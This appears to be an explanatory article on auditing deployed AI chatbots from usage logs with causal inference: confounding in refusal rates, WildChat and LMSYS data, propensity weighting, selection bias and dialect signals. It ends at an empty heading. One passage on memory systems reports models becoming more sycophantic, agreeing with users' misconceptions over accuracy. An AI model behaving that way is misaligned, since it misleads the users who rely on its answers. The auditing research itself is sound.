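# Auditing deployed AI systems from usage logs with observational causal inference

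## Usage logs, audits and the problem of comparing unlike users

Auditing a deployed AI system from its usage logs means using records of real use to work out how the system treats people and how they react to it. A usage log records the inputs, outputs, time and settings of each interaction, along with whatever details about the user the operator kept. Observational causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates effects from such records when nobody ran an experiment. A typical question is whether a chatbot refuses speakers of one language more often than speakers of another. The operator can easily calculate the percentage of requests refused in each language, and the two percentages will almost certainly differ, but this may be because speakers of the two languages ask for different things.

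*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's account of a tool that groups conversations with its Claude models by subject, reports that economic theory, elder care and anime came up significantly more often in non-English conversations than in English ones. If a model refuses some subjects more than others, these differences can make refusal rates vary between languages even when language doesn't affect the model's decisions.

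Suppose a log holds 1,000 conversations in language A, 200 of them on risky topics, and 1,000 in language B, 500 of them on risky topics. The model refuses 20% of risky requests and 2% of benign ones, regardless of who asks.

| | Risky conversations | Refused | Benign conversations | Refused | Raw refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 200 | 40 | 800 | 16 | 5.6% |
| Language B | 500 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 11.0% |

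Speakers of B meet a refusal about twice as often. Within risky topics, though, the rate is 20% for both groups, and within benign topics it is 2% for both, so the gap vanishes once the auditor compares like with like. (Whether topic is something an auditor should hold fixed depends on what the audit is for.)

Language itself may also affect refusal rates. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark with questions chosen in advance, tested four commercial models in nine languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused no questions in English or German, 1.50% in Swahili and 2.00% in Zulu. If the 3,600 responses per model divide evenly among the languages, that is only about six refusals in Swahili and eight in Zulu. A raw rate from a log could easily hide an effect of that size, or show one many times larger solely because of a difference in topics.

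### What a log holds, and who can see it

A chatbot's log holds the text of each message and reply, usually with the model version and a timestamp, and sometimes with an account number or the sampling settings that control how random the replies are. A recommender's log may hold, for each visit, the items the system ranked, their scores and positions, and what the person clicked, watched or skipped. The person doesn't type a request, so the input is largely their history, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. A moderation classifier's log holds the item, its score, the threshold applied and the action taken, and perhaps a later appeal.

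Moderation logs seldom record the correct label for a conversation. To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic therefore had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations for concern on a scale of 1 to 5. *Clio* compares the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements included harmless requests for help with résumés, which the classifiers often flagged, possibly because résumés contain many personal details. Because the ratings are also a model's judgements, this kind of audit compares one classifier with another.

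Most audits of AI systems have not used logs. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits, defined as empirical studies that look for potentially problematic behaviour in a public algorithmic system. Search engines were the most common target, followed by advertising and recommendation systems. The auditors read code, queried systems directly, ran programs that posed as users, or hired real users to test the systems. Bandy's classification of methods has no category for analysing an operator's own records. The review also excluded nine studies of how people perceive or experience an algorithm, because they examined human behaviour rather than the machine's.

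A causal study of usage logs estimates the effect of one factor, the treatment, on another, the outcome. The effect can run from user to system or from system to user, and a study of one direction provides no evidence about the other. For example, an auditor might study how a user's language affects whether the system refuses a request, or how a refusal affects whether the user writes again.

An AI system's operator has the most access to its usage logs, but often not full access. Anthropic, for example, left business and zero-retention customers out of its analysis of use, and lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results of safety investigations. A business customer that builds a product on another company's model sees its own users' conversations and little else. *EduWild* (2026) shows what such a log can look like. It collects 1,726 conversations with chatbots that educators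 had configured on a third-party platform. End users joined through anonymous links, so no record includes a user identifier, and in 741 of the conversations educators were testing their own chatbots. An auditor has to remove those tests before drawing conclusions about the intended audience.

Outside researchers have the most difficulty getting data because the companies own and guard it, a problem noted in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). They can ask people to hand over their histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the United States, whom a data company recruited and paid. Researchers can also gather what users have already made public. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 142,808 conversations collected from shared links on five commercial chatbots. But people choose what to share, and they may be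 less likely to share a conversation that ended in a refusal, or more likely if the refusal was silly enough. Regulators see what the law entitles them to demand, and access rules and missing user details limit every audit.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Much of the public research relies on two collections, both from free services that researchers ran themselves.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their chats. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, the service collected about 2.7 million turns, each consisting of one user message and its reply. The researchers joined the turns into conversations by matching chat history, internet (IP) address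 and browser details. The paper reports 1,039,785 conversations in one place and 1,009,245 in another, from 204,736 IP addresses. English accounts for 53% of turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

By the end of July 2025, the collection had grown to 4,743,336 conversations, more than half of them with GPT-4o, according to the dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025). Researchers must justify a request for this full version, which includes toxic material. The open version leaves that material out and has about 3.2 million conversations.

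A WildChat record holds the text, the model, timestamps, the detected language, the output of two moderation classifiers, a scrambled ("hashed") IP address, the country and state, and the browser header. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, also reports sampling settings for each message. The records don't include age, gender or an account. The IP address is a rough stand-in for a person, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Language is detected from the text, so a Russian speaker who writes in English is recorded under English. WildChat conversations are also not quite the same as ChatGPT conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the dataset, notes that the ChatGPT website may add hidden instructions that the institute's own service, connected directly to the models, did not.

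Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the second log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, between April and August 2023 from their demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. It has one million conversations with 25 models from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors could chat with one model, with two that they picked, or with two anonymous ones that the site picked at random. Each record holds a conversation number, the model's name, the text, a language tag and moderation output for each message. Kireyev points out that the release has no user identifier, timestamp or sampling settings, although users could change those settings. It also has no votes on which reply was better. The records don't show which of the three interfaces the user chose, so an auditor cannot tell which conversations were with randomly assigned models.

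The models in LMSYS-Chat-1M did not receive the same requests. Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged something the user had written. It flagged user messages in 7,083 of Vicuna-33B's 31,111 conversations (23%), but in only 831 of 29,971 (under 3%) for Llama-2-13B-chat, a heavily safety-trained model from Meta. Flagged replies appeared in 22% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and 0.2% with Llama-2. Users account for part of this hundredfold gap, but probably not for much of it, because Llama-2 produced flagged replies in only 53 conversations, compared with 831 that had flagged user messages, while Vicuna-33B produced them in 6,721, compared with 7,083.

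Neither WildChat nor the LMSYS log represents the public. WildChat's creators expect that most of their users have some connection to information technology, and suspect that anonymity attracted people with toxic requests. Zheng and colleagues describe LMSYS users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out models, and some of the prompts appear to be written by scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, judge WildChat to be closer to users' real needs. In their samples, refusals made up around 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat.

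Those rates depend heavily on what the analyst counts. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found a refusal in 138 of 450 labelled WildChat conversations (30.7%), but its selection method favoured conversations in which the model refused or otherwise did not simply write a program. It also found refusals in 36.0% of the GPT-3.5 conversations and 27.2% of the GPT-4 conversations, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The difference was no longer significant (p = 0.079) once the analysis accounted for several conversations coming from the same IP address. Ten conversations from one user carry less information than ten from ten people, and an auditor whose log has no user identifiers has to guess which it contains.

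### Potential outcomes and the conditions for a fair comparison

Statisticians make "comparing like with like" precise with potential outcomes. For conversation i, let Tᵢ be 1 if the conversation is in language B and 0 if it is in language A. Let Yᵢ(1) be 1 if the model would refuse in language B and 0 if it would answer, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same outcome for the same conversation in language A. The effect of language on this conversation is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). The log records only one of these outcomes, so nobody can compute the effect for a single conversation, and auditors estimate averages instead. The notation also assumes that one conversation's language does not affect another's outcome, which may be false when the same person tries again after a refusal.

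The exact average that a study aims at is its estimand. Two are common, with E standing for an average:

Average treatment effect (ATE) = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

The average treatment effect (ATE) covers every conversation in the log, while the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only those in language B. The two can differ. If the model in the example instead refused 26% of risky requests in B and everything else stayed the same, language would add 6 points to the refusal rate on risky topics and nothing on benign ones. The ATT would then be 3.0 points, because half of the B conversations are risky, and the ATE would be 2.1 points, because only 35% of all 2,000 conversations are. Both are correct, so an audit that reports "the effect of language" without saying which conversations it covers is incomplete.

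The raw gap mixes the effect with something else:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = ATT + { E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] }

The term in braces is the difference that would remain if every conversation had been in language A. In the original example, the ATT is zero and this term is the full 5.4 points. In the altered example, the raw gap of 8.4 points is the sum of an ATT of 3.0 and the same 5.4. The term is usually nonzero because of a confounder, which is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a paper on experiments with simulated users, gives the corresponding condition for the ATE. The observed difference equals the ATE when the users' unrecorded attributes have the same distribution in both groups, as random assignment would ensure.

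Without random assignment an auditor has to assume something in its place. Let X stand for the recorded features of a conversation, such as its topic. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among conversations alike on X, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X

In the example, this assumption means that requests on the same topic would be refused equally often in both language groups if they were all written in the same language. An auditor cannot confirm this from the log, which doesn't show how the system would have responded to each request in the other language. The assumption would fail if "risky" covered questions about medicines in one language and explosives in the other.

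Matching users on coarse categories may not make them comparable. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish WildChat from LMSYS conversations using only the users' messages. It was 78.7% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When they selected subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks and kinds of follow-up, and with matching message lengths and numbers of turns, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. The experiment compared two websites rather than two groups of speakers, and a difference in wording need not affect refusals. Still, two sets of users can match on every category an auditor is likely to record but differ considerably in what they write.

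Adjustment also requires overlap: for every kind of conversation, the log must contain examples both with and without the treatment. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability of treatment given the recorded features, and overlap means that it never reaches 0 or 1:

e(x) = Pr(T = 1 | X = x), with 0 < e(x) < 1

In the example it is 500/700, or 0.71, for risky conversations and 500/1,300, or 0.38, for benign ones. Under both assumptions the log determines the ATT. The auditor takes the difference in refusal rates within each topic and averages these differences using the topic mix of language B:

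ATT = Σₓ Pr(X = x | T = 1) × { E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x] }

This is trivial with two topics, but with thousands of features hardly any two conversations are alike on all of them, so the propensity score becomes useful. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that if unconfoundedness holds given X, it also holds given the single number e(X). One option is to weight each language-A conversation by e/(1 − e). Each risky conversation then counts 2.5 times and each benign one 0.625 times, so the 200 risky and 800 benign conversations count as 500 each. The weighted refusal rate for A is 11.0%, the same as for B.

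Kireyev's study used real logs to estimate how a model's refusals affect whether users write again. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway, so adjusting for the prompt's content and riskiness cut the difference to about 3 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The method failed for Llama-2-13b-chat because there were too few answered prompts to compare with the refused ones. That model refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated probability of refusal was above 0.9.

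### When an experiment is out of reach

Random assignment would make most of this unnecessary, and operators routinely run randomised comparisons of two versions of a product, known as A/B tests. Kireyev prefers an A/B test where one is available, but explains why refusals often do not allow it. To learn what a refusal does, the operator would have to answer some of the dangerous requests that its policy exists to refuse. An experiment run today cannot measure how a retired model, such as the GPT-4 of March 2023, affected its users. A company that rents a model through a fixed interface cannot control when the model refuses, and an outside auditor usually has no control over the system.

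Auditors can use four designs to try to estimate from logs what an experiment would have shown. Matching and weighting compare treated conversations with untreated ones that look the same on everything recorded, and rely on unconfoundedness. A natural experiment uses an event that changed the system for reasons unrelated to the users' requests, such as an update or an outage. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as posts that scored close to the cutoff for removal. An instrumental variable shifts the treatment and can affect the outcome only through it, so the auditor can estimate the treatment's effect using only the variation in treatment that the instrument causes.

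## What it means for a model to respond to a user attribute

An auditor can use the same log, with its column of users' ages, to study effects in either direction between user and system. If the auditor asks whether a chatbot refuses older users more often, the effect runs from user to system and age is the treatment. If the question is whether refusals cause older users to leave, the effect runs from system to user, so the refusal is the treatment and age only defines the group that the estimate covers.

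### Explicit and implicit routes

A language model receives text, and sometimes images or sound. A user's attribute can affect the output only if that input contains information about it, or if the attribute helps determine which model gets the input.

Some information about the user reaches the model explicitly. A user may write "I'm 15", or the operator's software may add a stored name, location or subscription plan to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the conversation. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's memory can keep a user's name for later chats, whether the user stated it or only implied it. Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name.

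A model can also pick up an attribute implicitly, from dialect, spelling, choice of topic, or things the user mentioned in earlier conversations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had five open models recommend films at the end of short conversations. Each conversation had a neutral version and versions with cues such as slang, food or hobbies, none of which named a group. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models. Cues associated with White users shifted none, possibly because the default recommendations already resemble what the models would offer a White user. When a conversation carried cues to two attributes, the shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts, so an auditor who measures race and age separately can't add the results to get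 their combined effect.

Stating an attribute and implying it can have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the same writing tasks with different introductions. The models refused more often when the introduction described the user as a Black man, but almost never refused when it was written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It therefore makes little sense to ask how these models respond to Black users in general, because the average in a log would depend on how many of those users state their race and how many write in dialect.

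### The stateless-model argument

A language model is normally stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a chatbot appears to remember a user, its software has put the remembered material back into the input. The output, Y, is then a function of three things:

Y = f(S, R, ε)

S is the signal that carries the attribute, such as a stored name. R is everything else that determines the response: the request, the system prompt, any memory, the settings and the model version. ε is the randomness that the system uses when it picks words. Let U be any hidden trait of the user, such as true age or motive. Since the system draws ε without reference to the user, two users with the same S and R face the same probability of every output:

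Pr(Y | S, R, U) = Pr(Y | S, R)

A stateless model has no information about a user beyond its input. A loan officer, by contrast, may react to an accent or a coat that never appears in the file, and someone who audits the officer from the files can't rule this out.

The argument also yields unconfoundedness, which auditors normally have to assume. The potential output under signal s is f(s, R, ε). Once R is fixed, only ε can vary, and ε is unrelated to the signal the user happened to have. So, for any two signals s and s′:

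{Y(s), Y(s′)} ⊥ S | R

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, formally assume that, given the context and the choice of model, the user's hidden state has no further influence on the generated output. They don't extend this assumption to how users judge the output. Auditors studying how a system affects its users shouldn't either, because what someone does after a refusal depends on deadlines, moods and alternatives that logs don't record.

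Even for the effect from user to system, the argument is of limited use in practice because R includes the full text of the request. Hardly any two users send the same long text, so there is almost no overlap. An auditor has to replace R with a summary, such as topic and length, and whatever the summary leaves out can confound the comparison again. If the model is still available, the auditor can avoid this problem by replaying a logged input with only the signal changed.

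The argument also fails if the log omits part of the input. Jin and Syrgkanis require the recorded context to include every input that affected the model in deployment, but logs often lack the memory, the system prompt, the rule that chose which model handled the request, or a flag on the account. Suppose a flag triggers stricter instructions, and the model refuses a certain request 50% of the time with the flag and 10% without it. If 5% of group A's accounts and 20% of group B's have the flag, the refusal rates for identical logged requests will be 12% and 18%. The auditor can't explain this 6-point gap from the text. The gap would reflect past behaviour if that was why the operator flagged the accounts, but if the operator flagged them partly because of group membership, it would be a real effect of the attribute that arises outside the model.

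Memory is probably the most common omission from logs. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with memory, points out that a user's belief can influence an answer without being restated. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems with five families of models on conversations in which users had expressed misconceptions. Rates of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, were up to 40% higher with memory than in baselines that kept the conversation in the model's context. The main cause was likely that the memory systems stored snippets of what users had said and dropped the corrections. A log of only prompts and replies would show the same question getting different answers without showing why.

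### Total and direct effects

In the earlier example of refusals in two languages, speakers of B were refused more often only because they raised risky topics more often. Whether topic is a confounder or a mediator depends on what the auditor imagines changing. If the auditor imagines changing the language of a finished request, the topic is already fixed, and differences in topic confound the comparison. If the auditor imagines changing the user's language community, the user might also ask about other things, so topic is a mediator and part of the effect passes through it.

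Let X(1) be the topic a user would raise as a speaker of B and X(0) the topic the same user would raise as a speaker of A. Let Y(t, x) be the outcome with language t and topic x. The two estimands are:

Total effect = E[Y(1, X(1)) − Y(0, X(0))]

Direct effect at topic x = E[Y(1, x) − Y(0, x)]

In the example, the total effect is the full raw gap of 5.4 points, provided that nothing else, such as age, explains why the two groups differ in topic. The direct effect is zero for both topics. An auditor who wants to measure the total effect will miss all of it by adjusting for topic. But the adjustment is necessary to test whether the model treats similar requests the same way, because without it the auditor will mistake the raw gap for bias.

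When both effects exist, there is more than one way to divide the total between them. In the altered version of the example, where language also affected refusals of risky requests, the gap of 8.4 points split into 3.0 for language and 5.4 for topic. That split averages the direct effect of language over the topics that speakers of B raise. Averaging over the topics that speakers of A raise gives a direct effect of only 1.2 points and leaves 7.2 for topic. Auditors who report a direct effect therefore have to state which group's topics they averaged over.

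*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a case with the same structure. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied to its graduate school. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places relative to applicants, and it disappeared within departments. Comparing applicants within departments addresses whether admissions committees favoured men, but someone asking whether women had an equal chance of graduate study at Berkeley might object that the university decided how many places each department had. An operator likewise decides which topics its model refuses, so a regulator may care about the total effect even if the direct effect is zero.

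Topic labels create another problem if a classifier assigns them. Haq and Saldías cite earlier findings that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English. If such a detector labels requests as risky, dialect affects the label, and comparing requests with the same label can hide some of the difference in treatment that the auditor is looking for.

### Selection into the log

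A log may also include only some conversations, such as those a safety classifier flagged for review. Suppose 1,000 users write in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect, and each group sends 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones. The model refuses 60% of dangerous requests from each group, but it refuses 5% of harmless requests in standard English and 10% in dialect. The classifier flags every dangerous request and mistakenly flags 100 harmless requests in dialect.

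| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 105 (10.5%) | 150 (15.0%) |
| Requests in the log | 100 | 200 |
| Refused among those in the log | 60 (60%) | 70 (35%) |

The model refuses dialect speakers more often, but it appears far more lenient with them in the log because the classifier's bias has filled the dialect group with harmless requests.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) analyses this problem in police records, which include only the people whom officers stopped. If officers stop white people only for serious offences but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing, the recorded stops of white people will be more dangerous on average. Comparing how often officers used force could then understate bias against minorities or even suggest bias against white people. The paper divides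 encounters by whether officers would have stopped anyone in that situation, only a minority civilian, only a white civilian or nobody. Recorded stops of minority civilians include the first two kinds, and recorded stops of white civilians include the first and third. The analyst can't tell which kind a particular stop was, so adding control variables often doesn't solve the problem.

The correction can be large. In data from New York City for 2003 to 2013, an analysis that ignored selection implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias. Knox and colleagues put the number at about 56,000. Their correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%. These figures depend on assumptions, including one about the share of stops of minority civilians that were discriminatory.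 *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) gives values of 0.32 for Black and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians, taken from separate research, and fixes a coding error that had applied 0.35 to both. The results changed only slightly. An auditor of an AI system could make the same kind of correction, but would need a count of the conversations that never entered the log.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that selected records can still answer a narrower question. They consider prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after reading the police report. Write M = 1 for people whom the police arrested, and Y(b) and Y(w) for the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black or as white. The estimand is:

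E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor perceived anyone's race. If the analyst has all the information the prosecutor used, and there are comparable cases for each perceived race, the analyst can estimate from the records how perceived race affected the prosecutor's decisions, but not the combined effect of discrimination by police and prosecutors.

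This reply works fairly well for AI systems, because a stateless model's full input is exactly the information it used. In the example, an auditor with complete inputs would correctly find that the model treats dangerous requests from the two groups alike. For harmless requests, though, the log has no standard-English conversations to compare with, so the auditor could not detect the real disparity.

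The approach of Gaebler and colleagues requires selection to come before the decision under study. Users usually opt in to a log before the first reply, so this selection mainly limits whom the results cover. Other kinds of selection happen after the model replies. Suppose a model refuses 10% of first requests from both group A and group B, and 80% of users in each group write again after an answer. After a refusal, 80% of group A write again but only 40% of group B do. An auditor who keeps only conversations with a second message will find first-turn refusals in 10% of A's conversations and 5.3% of B's, a disparity that comes entirely from how users respond to refusals. A file containing only refused conversations is even less useful for measuring refusal because every conversation in it has the same outcome.

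### Conversations with more than one turn

After the system's first reply, the user's messages are partly caused by what the system has written. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with a therapist and an internet troll whom an experimenter randomly assigns to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist steers the exchange back to civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the hostility escalates. Random assignment identifies the effect of getting the uncivil chatbot but not the effect of having an uncivil conversation, because the participants helped determine how uncivil their conversations became.

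Fresh and Shin distinguish the effects of the assigned condition, the policy that governs the chatbot's replies, the opening message, a single later message and the conversation as it actually unfolded. For an auditor interested in a user attribute, the corresponding choice is between holding the history of the conversation fixed and letting it develop. Let Hₜ be everything in the conversation before the system's reply at turn t:

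Effect on reply t with history h held fixed = E[Yₜ(s, h) − Yₜ(s′, h)]

Effect on reply t through the whole conversation = E[Yₜ(s, Hₜ(s)) − Yₜ(s′, Hₜ(s′))]

Suppose a chatbot gives teenagers vaguer first answers, so they ask again more bluntly, which leads to refusals. An auditor who compares only teenagers and adults whose second messages were equally blunt would exclude this indirect effect and measure only the system's response to age at that point. Counting all refusals over the conversation would include the indirect effect, but also any differences in what teenagers and adults wanted to ask.

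The stateless-model argument still holds for each reply given its complete input, but not for a whole conversation given only the opening message, since a user's patience or expertise affects every later message. This is why Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their assumption to a single round. Eloundou and colleagues note that, for the same reason, researchers can't replay an entire chat under a different name, because the user might have written something else next if the first response had changed. It is easiest to measure how a system responds to users in first replies, but this misses anything that builds up later.

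### Can an attribute be a treatment?

All these estimands assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a user's attribute had been different. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes two parts of this objection. The same person can't receive both versions of the treatment. And if race begins at birth, a person's schooling, speech and dress all come after the treatment, so an analyst who holds them fixed removes part of the effect. It isn't clear what it means to ask how Eddie Murphy would fare at 23 if he were white and the rest of his life were unchanged.

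Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, respond by defining the treatment as someone's perception of the trait, rather than the trait itself. Perception can be varied, for example by sending an employer the same application under two different names. In a short post on the idea, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that treatment starts when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything settled earlier, such as the applicant's schooling, can then be held fixed.

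Kohler-Hausmann doesn't accept this solution, because her objection isn't about practicality. She argues that race is a social category created by slavery, segregation and other institutions, and that a name or skin colour only signals it. Changing the signal shows how people react to it. Whether the reaction is discrimination depends on what the category means and what fair treatment requires, which a causal estimate can't settle. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same criticism of the diagrams that researchers draw of cases like Berkeley. They think many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, whereas the diagrams treat sex and choice of department as separate parts that could be altered independently. On this view, an auditor who holds topic fixed may be removing part of the attribute.

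A first name in a chatbot's system prompt fits Greiner and Rubin's approach well. The auditor can replace Emily with Lakisha and leave the rest of the input unchanged, so the effect of the name on the reply is well defined. Timing matters if the system has memory, because the name may have affected earlier replies and, through them, the memory's current contents. Describing the result is harder. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite evidence that names associated with Black people also trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. Researchers have to decide whether such beliefs are part of perceiving race or something to control for, and they can't settle this from the data. Language models also link names to gender, religion and age, to varying extents. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination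 Research*, recommends measuring how much a signal changes the perceived social identity. An auditor could use many names and check how strongly the model associates each with a group. Without that check, finding no effect could mean that the model treats the groups alike or that it only weakly associates the names with race.

Dialect is harder to vary separately because it is part of how the request is written. Haq and Saldías left the task itself in standard English and rewrote only the instruction before it. The control version asked for a short one-sentence response. The AAVE version opened with "Yo", asked for help and requested a "quick lil'" response. The added informality and the appeal for help might each have reduced refusals. Haq and Saldías checked their wording against linguistic guides and present their results as responses to dialect signals, not to the way native speakers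 naturally write.

In a usage log, dialect would come with still more differences in phrasing and subject. An auditor would have to decide whether informality is part of the dialect or confounds its effect, and the estimate could change with that decision. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection mainly affects how the auditor may describe the effect of a name, but for a dialect it also affects the estimate. The auditor should therefore specify which features of the text count as the treatment before estimating anything.

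## Matching and weighting similar conversations

An auditor who adjusts for the text of requests must first decide which requests are similar enough to compare. Researchers usually do this with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The auditor can then pair treated and untreated requests that have similar embeddings, or weight the untreated requests so that as a group they resemble the treated ones. Both approaches rely on unconfoundedness, and both can be used to estimate the user's effect on the system or the system's effect on the user.

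Political scientists were matching texts before chatbots were common. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), Margaret Roberts, Brandon Stewart and Richard Nielsen compared Chinese social media users who had written nearly identical posts, only one of which the censors had removed. Almost the same design could be used to study a model's refusals, with refusal in place of censorship. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) compared ways of matching documents. In a medical example, it used text about patients' condition to help choose among untreated patients who matched about equally well on recorded measurements.

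Veitch, Sridhar and Blei reasoned in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) that adjustment needs only the aspects of a text that predict both the treatment and the outcome, so they trained embeddings to predict both. In partly simulated data, where the true effect was known, these embeddings gave better estimates than related embedding methods.

### From text to an estimate

The auditor usually takes the opening message and the first reply as the unit. After embedding each opening message, the auditor measures the similarity of two embeddings a and b by their cosine:

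cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. To match conversations, the auditor pairs each treated conversation with the most similar untreated one, and drops the treated conversation if no untreated one reaches a minimum similarity. Dropping conversations changes the estimand, because the result then covers only the treated conversations that had a match. To weight conversations, the auditor trains a model to predict the probability of treatment from the embedding. The predicted probability is the conversation's propensity score, e(X).

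The next step is to check whether the groups now look alike, using the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between the two groups' averages on a feature, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Analysts often treat values above 0.1 as a warning. In the running example, half the conversations in language B and a fifth of those in language A are risky, which gives a standardised difference of 0.66. Weighting by e/(1 − e) reduces it to zero.

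Weighting also costs information, which the effective sample size measures:

Effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The 1,000 conversations in A each have a weight of either 2.5 or 0.625, so together they carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. If overlap is poor, a few conversations get very large weights and this equivalent number falls sharply.

With N₁ treated conversations and wᵢ = e(Xᵢ)/(1 − e(Xᵢ)), the inverse-propensity-weighted estimate is:

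ATT = (1/N₁) Σ(treated) Yᵢ − Σ(untreated) wᵢYᵢ / Σ(untreated) wᵢ

In the altered version of the example, where language also affects refusals of risky requests, the refusal rate in B is 14.0% and the weighted rate in A is 11.0%. The difference is the correct ATT of 3.0 points. (Weights of 1/e for B and 1/(1 − e) for A would give the ATE of 2.1 points instead.)

This estimate fails if the propensity model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator adds an outcome model, m₀(X), which predicts the outcome without treatment:

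ATT = (1/N₁) { Σ(treated) [Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)] − Σ(untreated) wᵢ[Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)] }

The first sum compares treated conversations with their predicted outcomes. The second uses the untreated conversations to correct the predictions. Suppose a careless auditor ignores topic in one model or the other, and so predicts a 5.6% refusal rate for everyone or gives everyone a propensity of 0.5:

| Outcome model | Propensity model | First part | Correction | Estimate |
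|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores topic | Uses topic | 8.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Uses topic | Ignores topic | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Ignores topic | Ignores topic | 8.4 | 0.0 | 8.4 |

Only one of the two models needs to be good, but if both are bad, the estimate may be no better than the raw gap. Neither model can adjust for a confounder that is missing from X. Auditors normally use cross-fitting, fitting the models on part of the data and applying them to the rest, so that a flexible model can't rely on outcomes it has memorised.

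The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. Conversations from one user resemble each other, so the auditor adds up each user's deviations before squaring them. Ten conversations that deviate in the same direction then count as one large deviation instead of ten small independent ones.

Even with these calculations, auditors still need to read the matched conversations. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) describes a method that selects the most closely matched pairs so that researchers can read their text notes. In one study, researchers who read the notes found two possible confounders that the structured data had missed, including an interest in playing sports. They searched the remaining notes for keywords and matched again, and the estimate rose slightly. An auditor could do the same with pairs of prompts.

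### What refusals do to users

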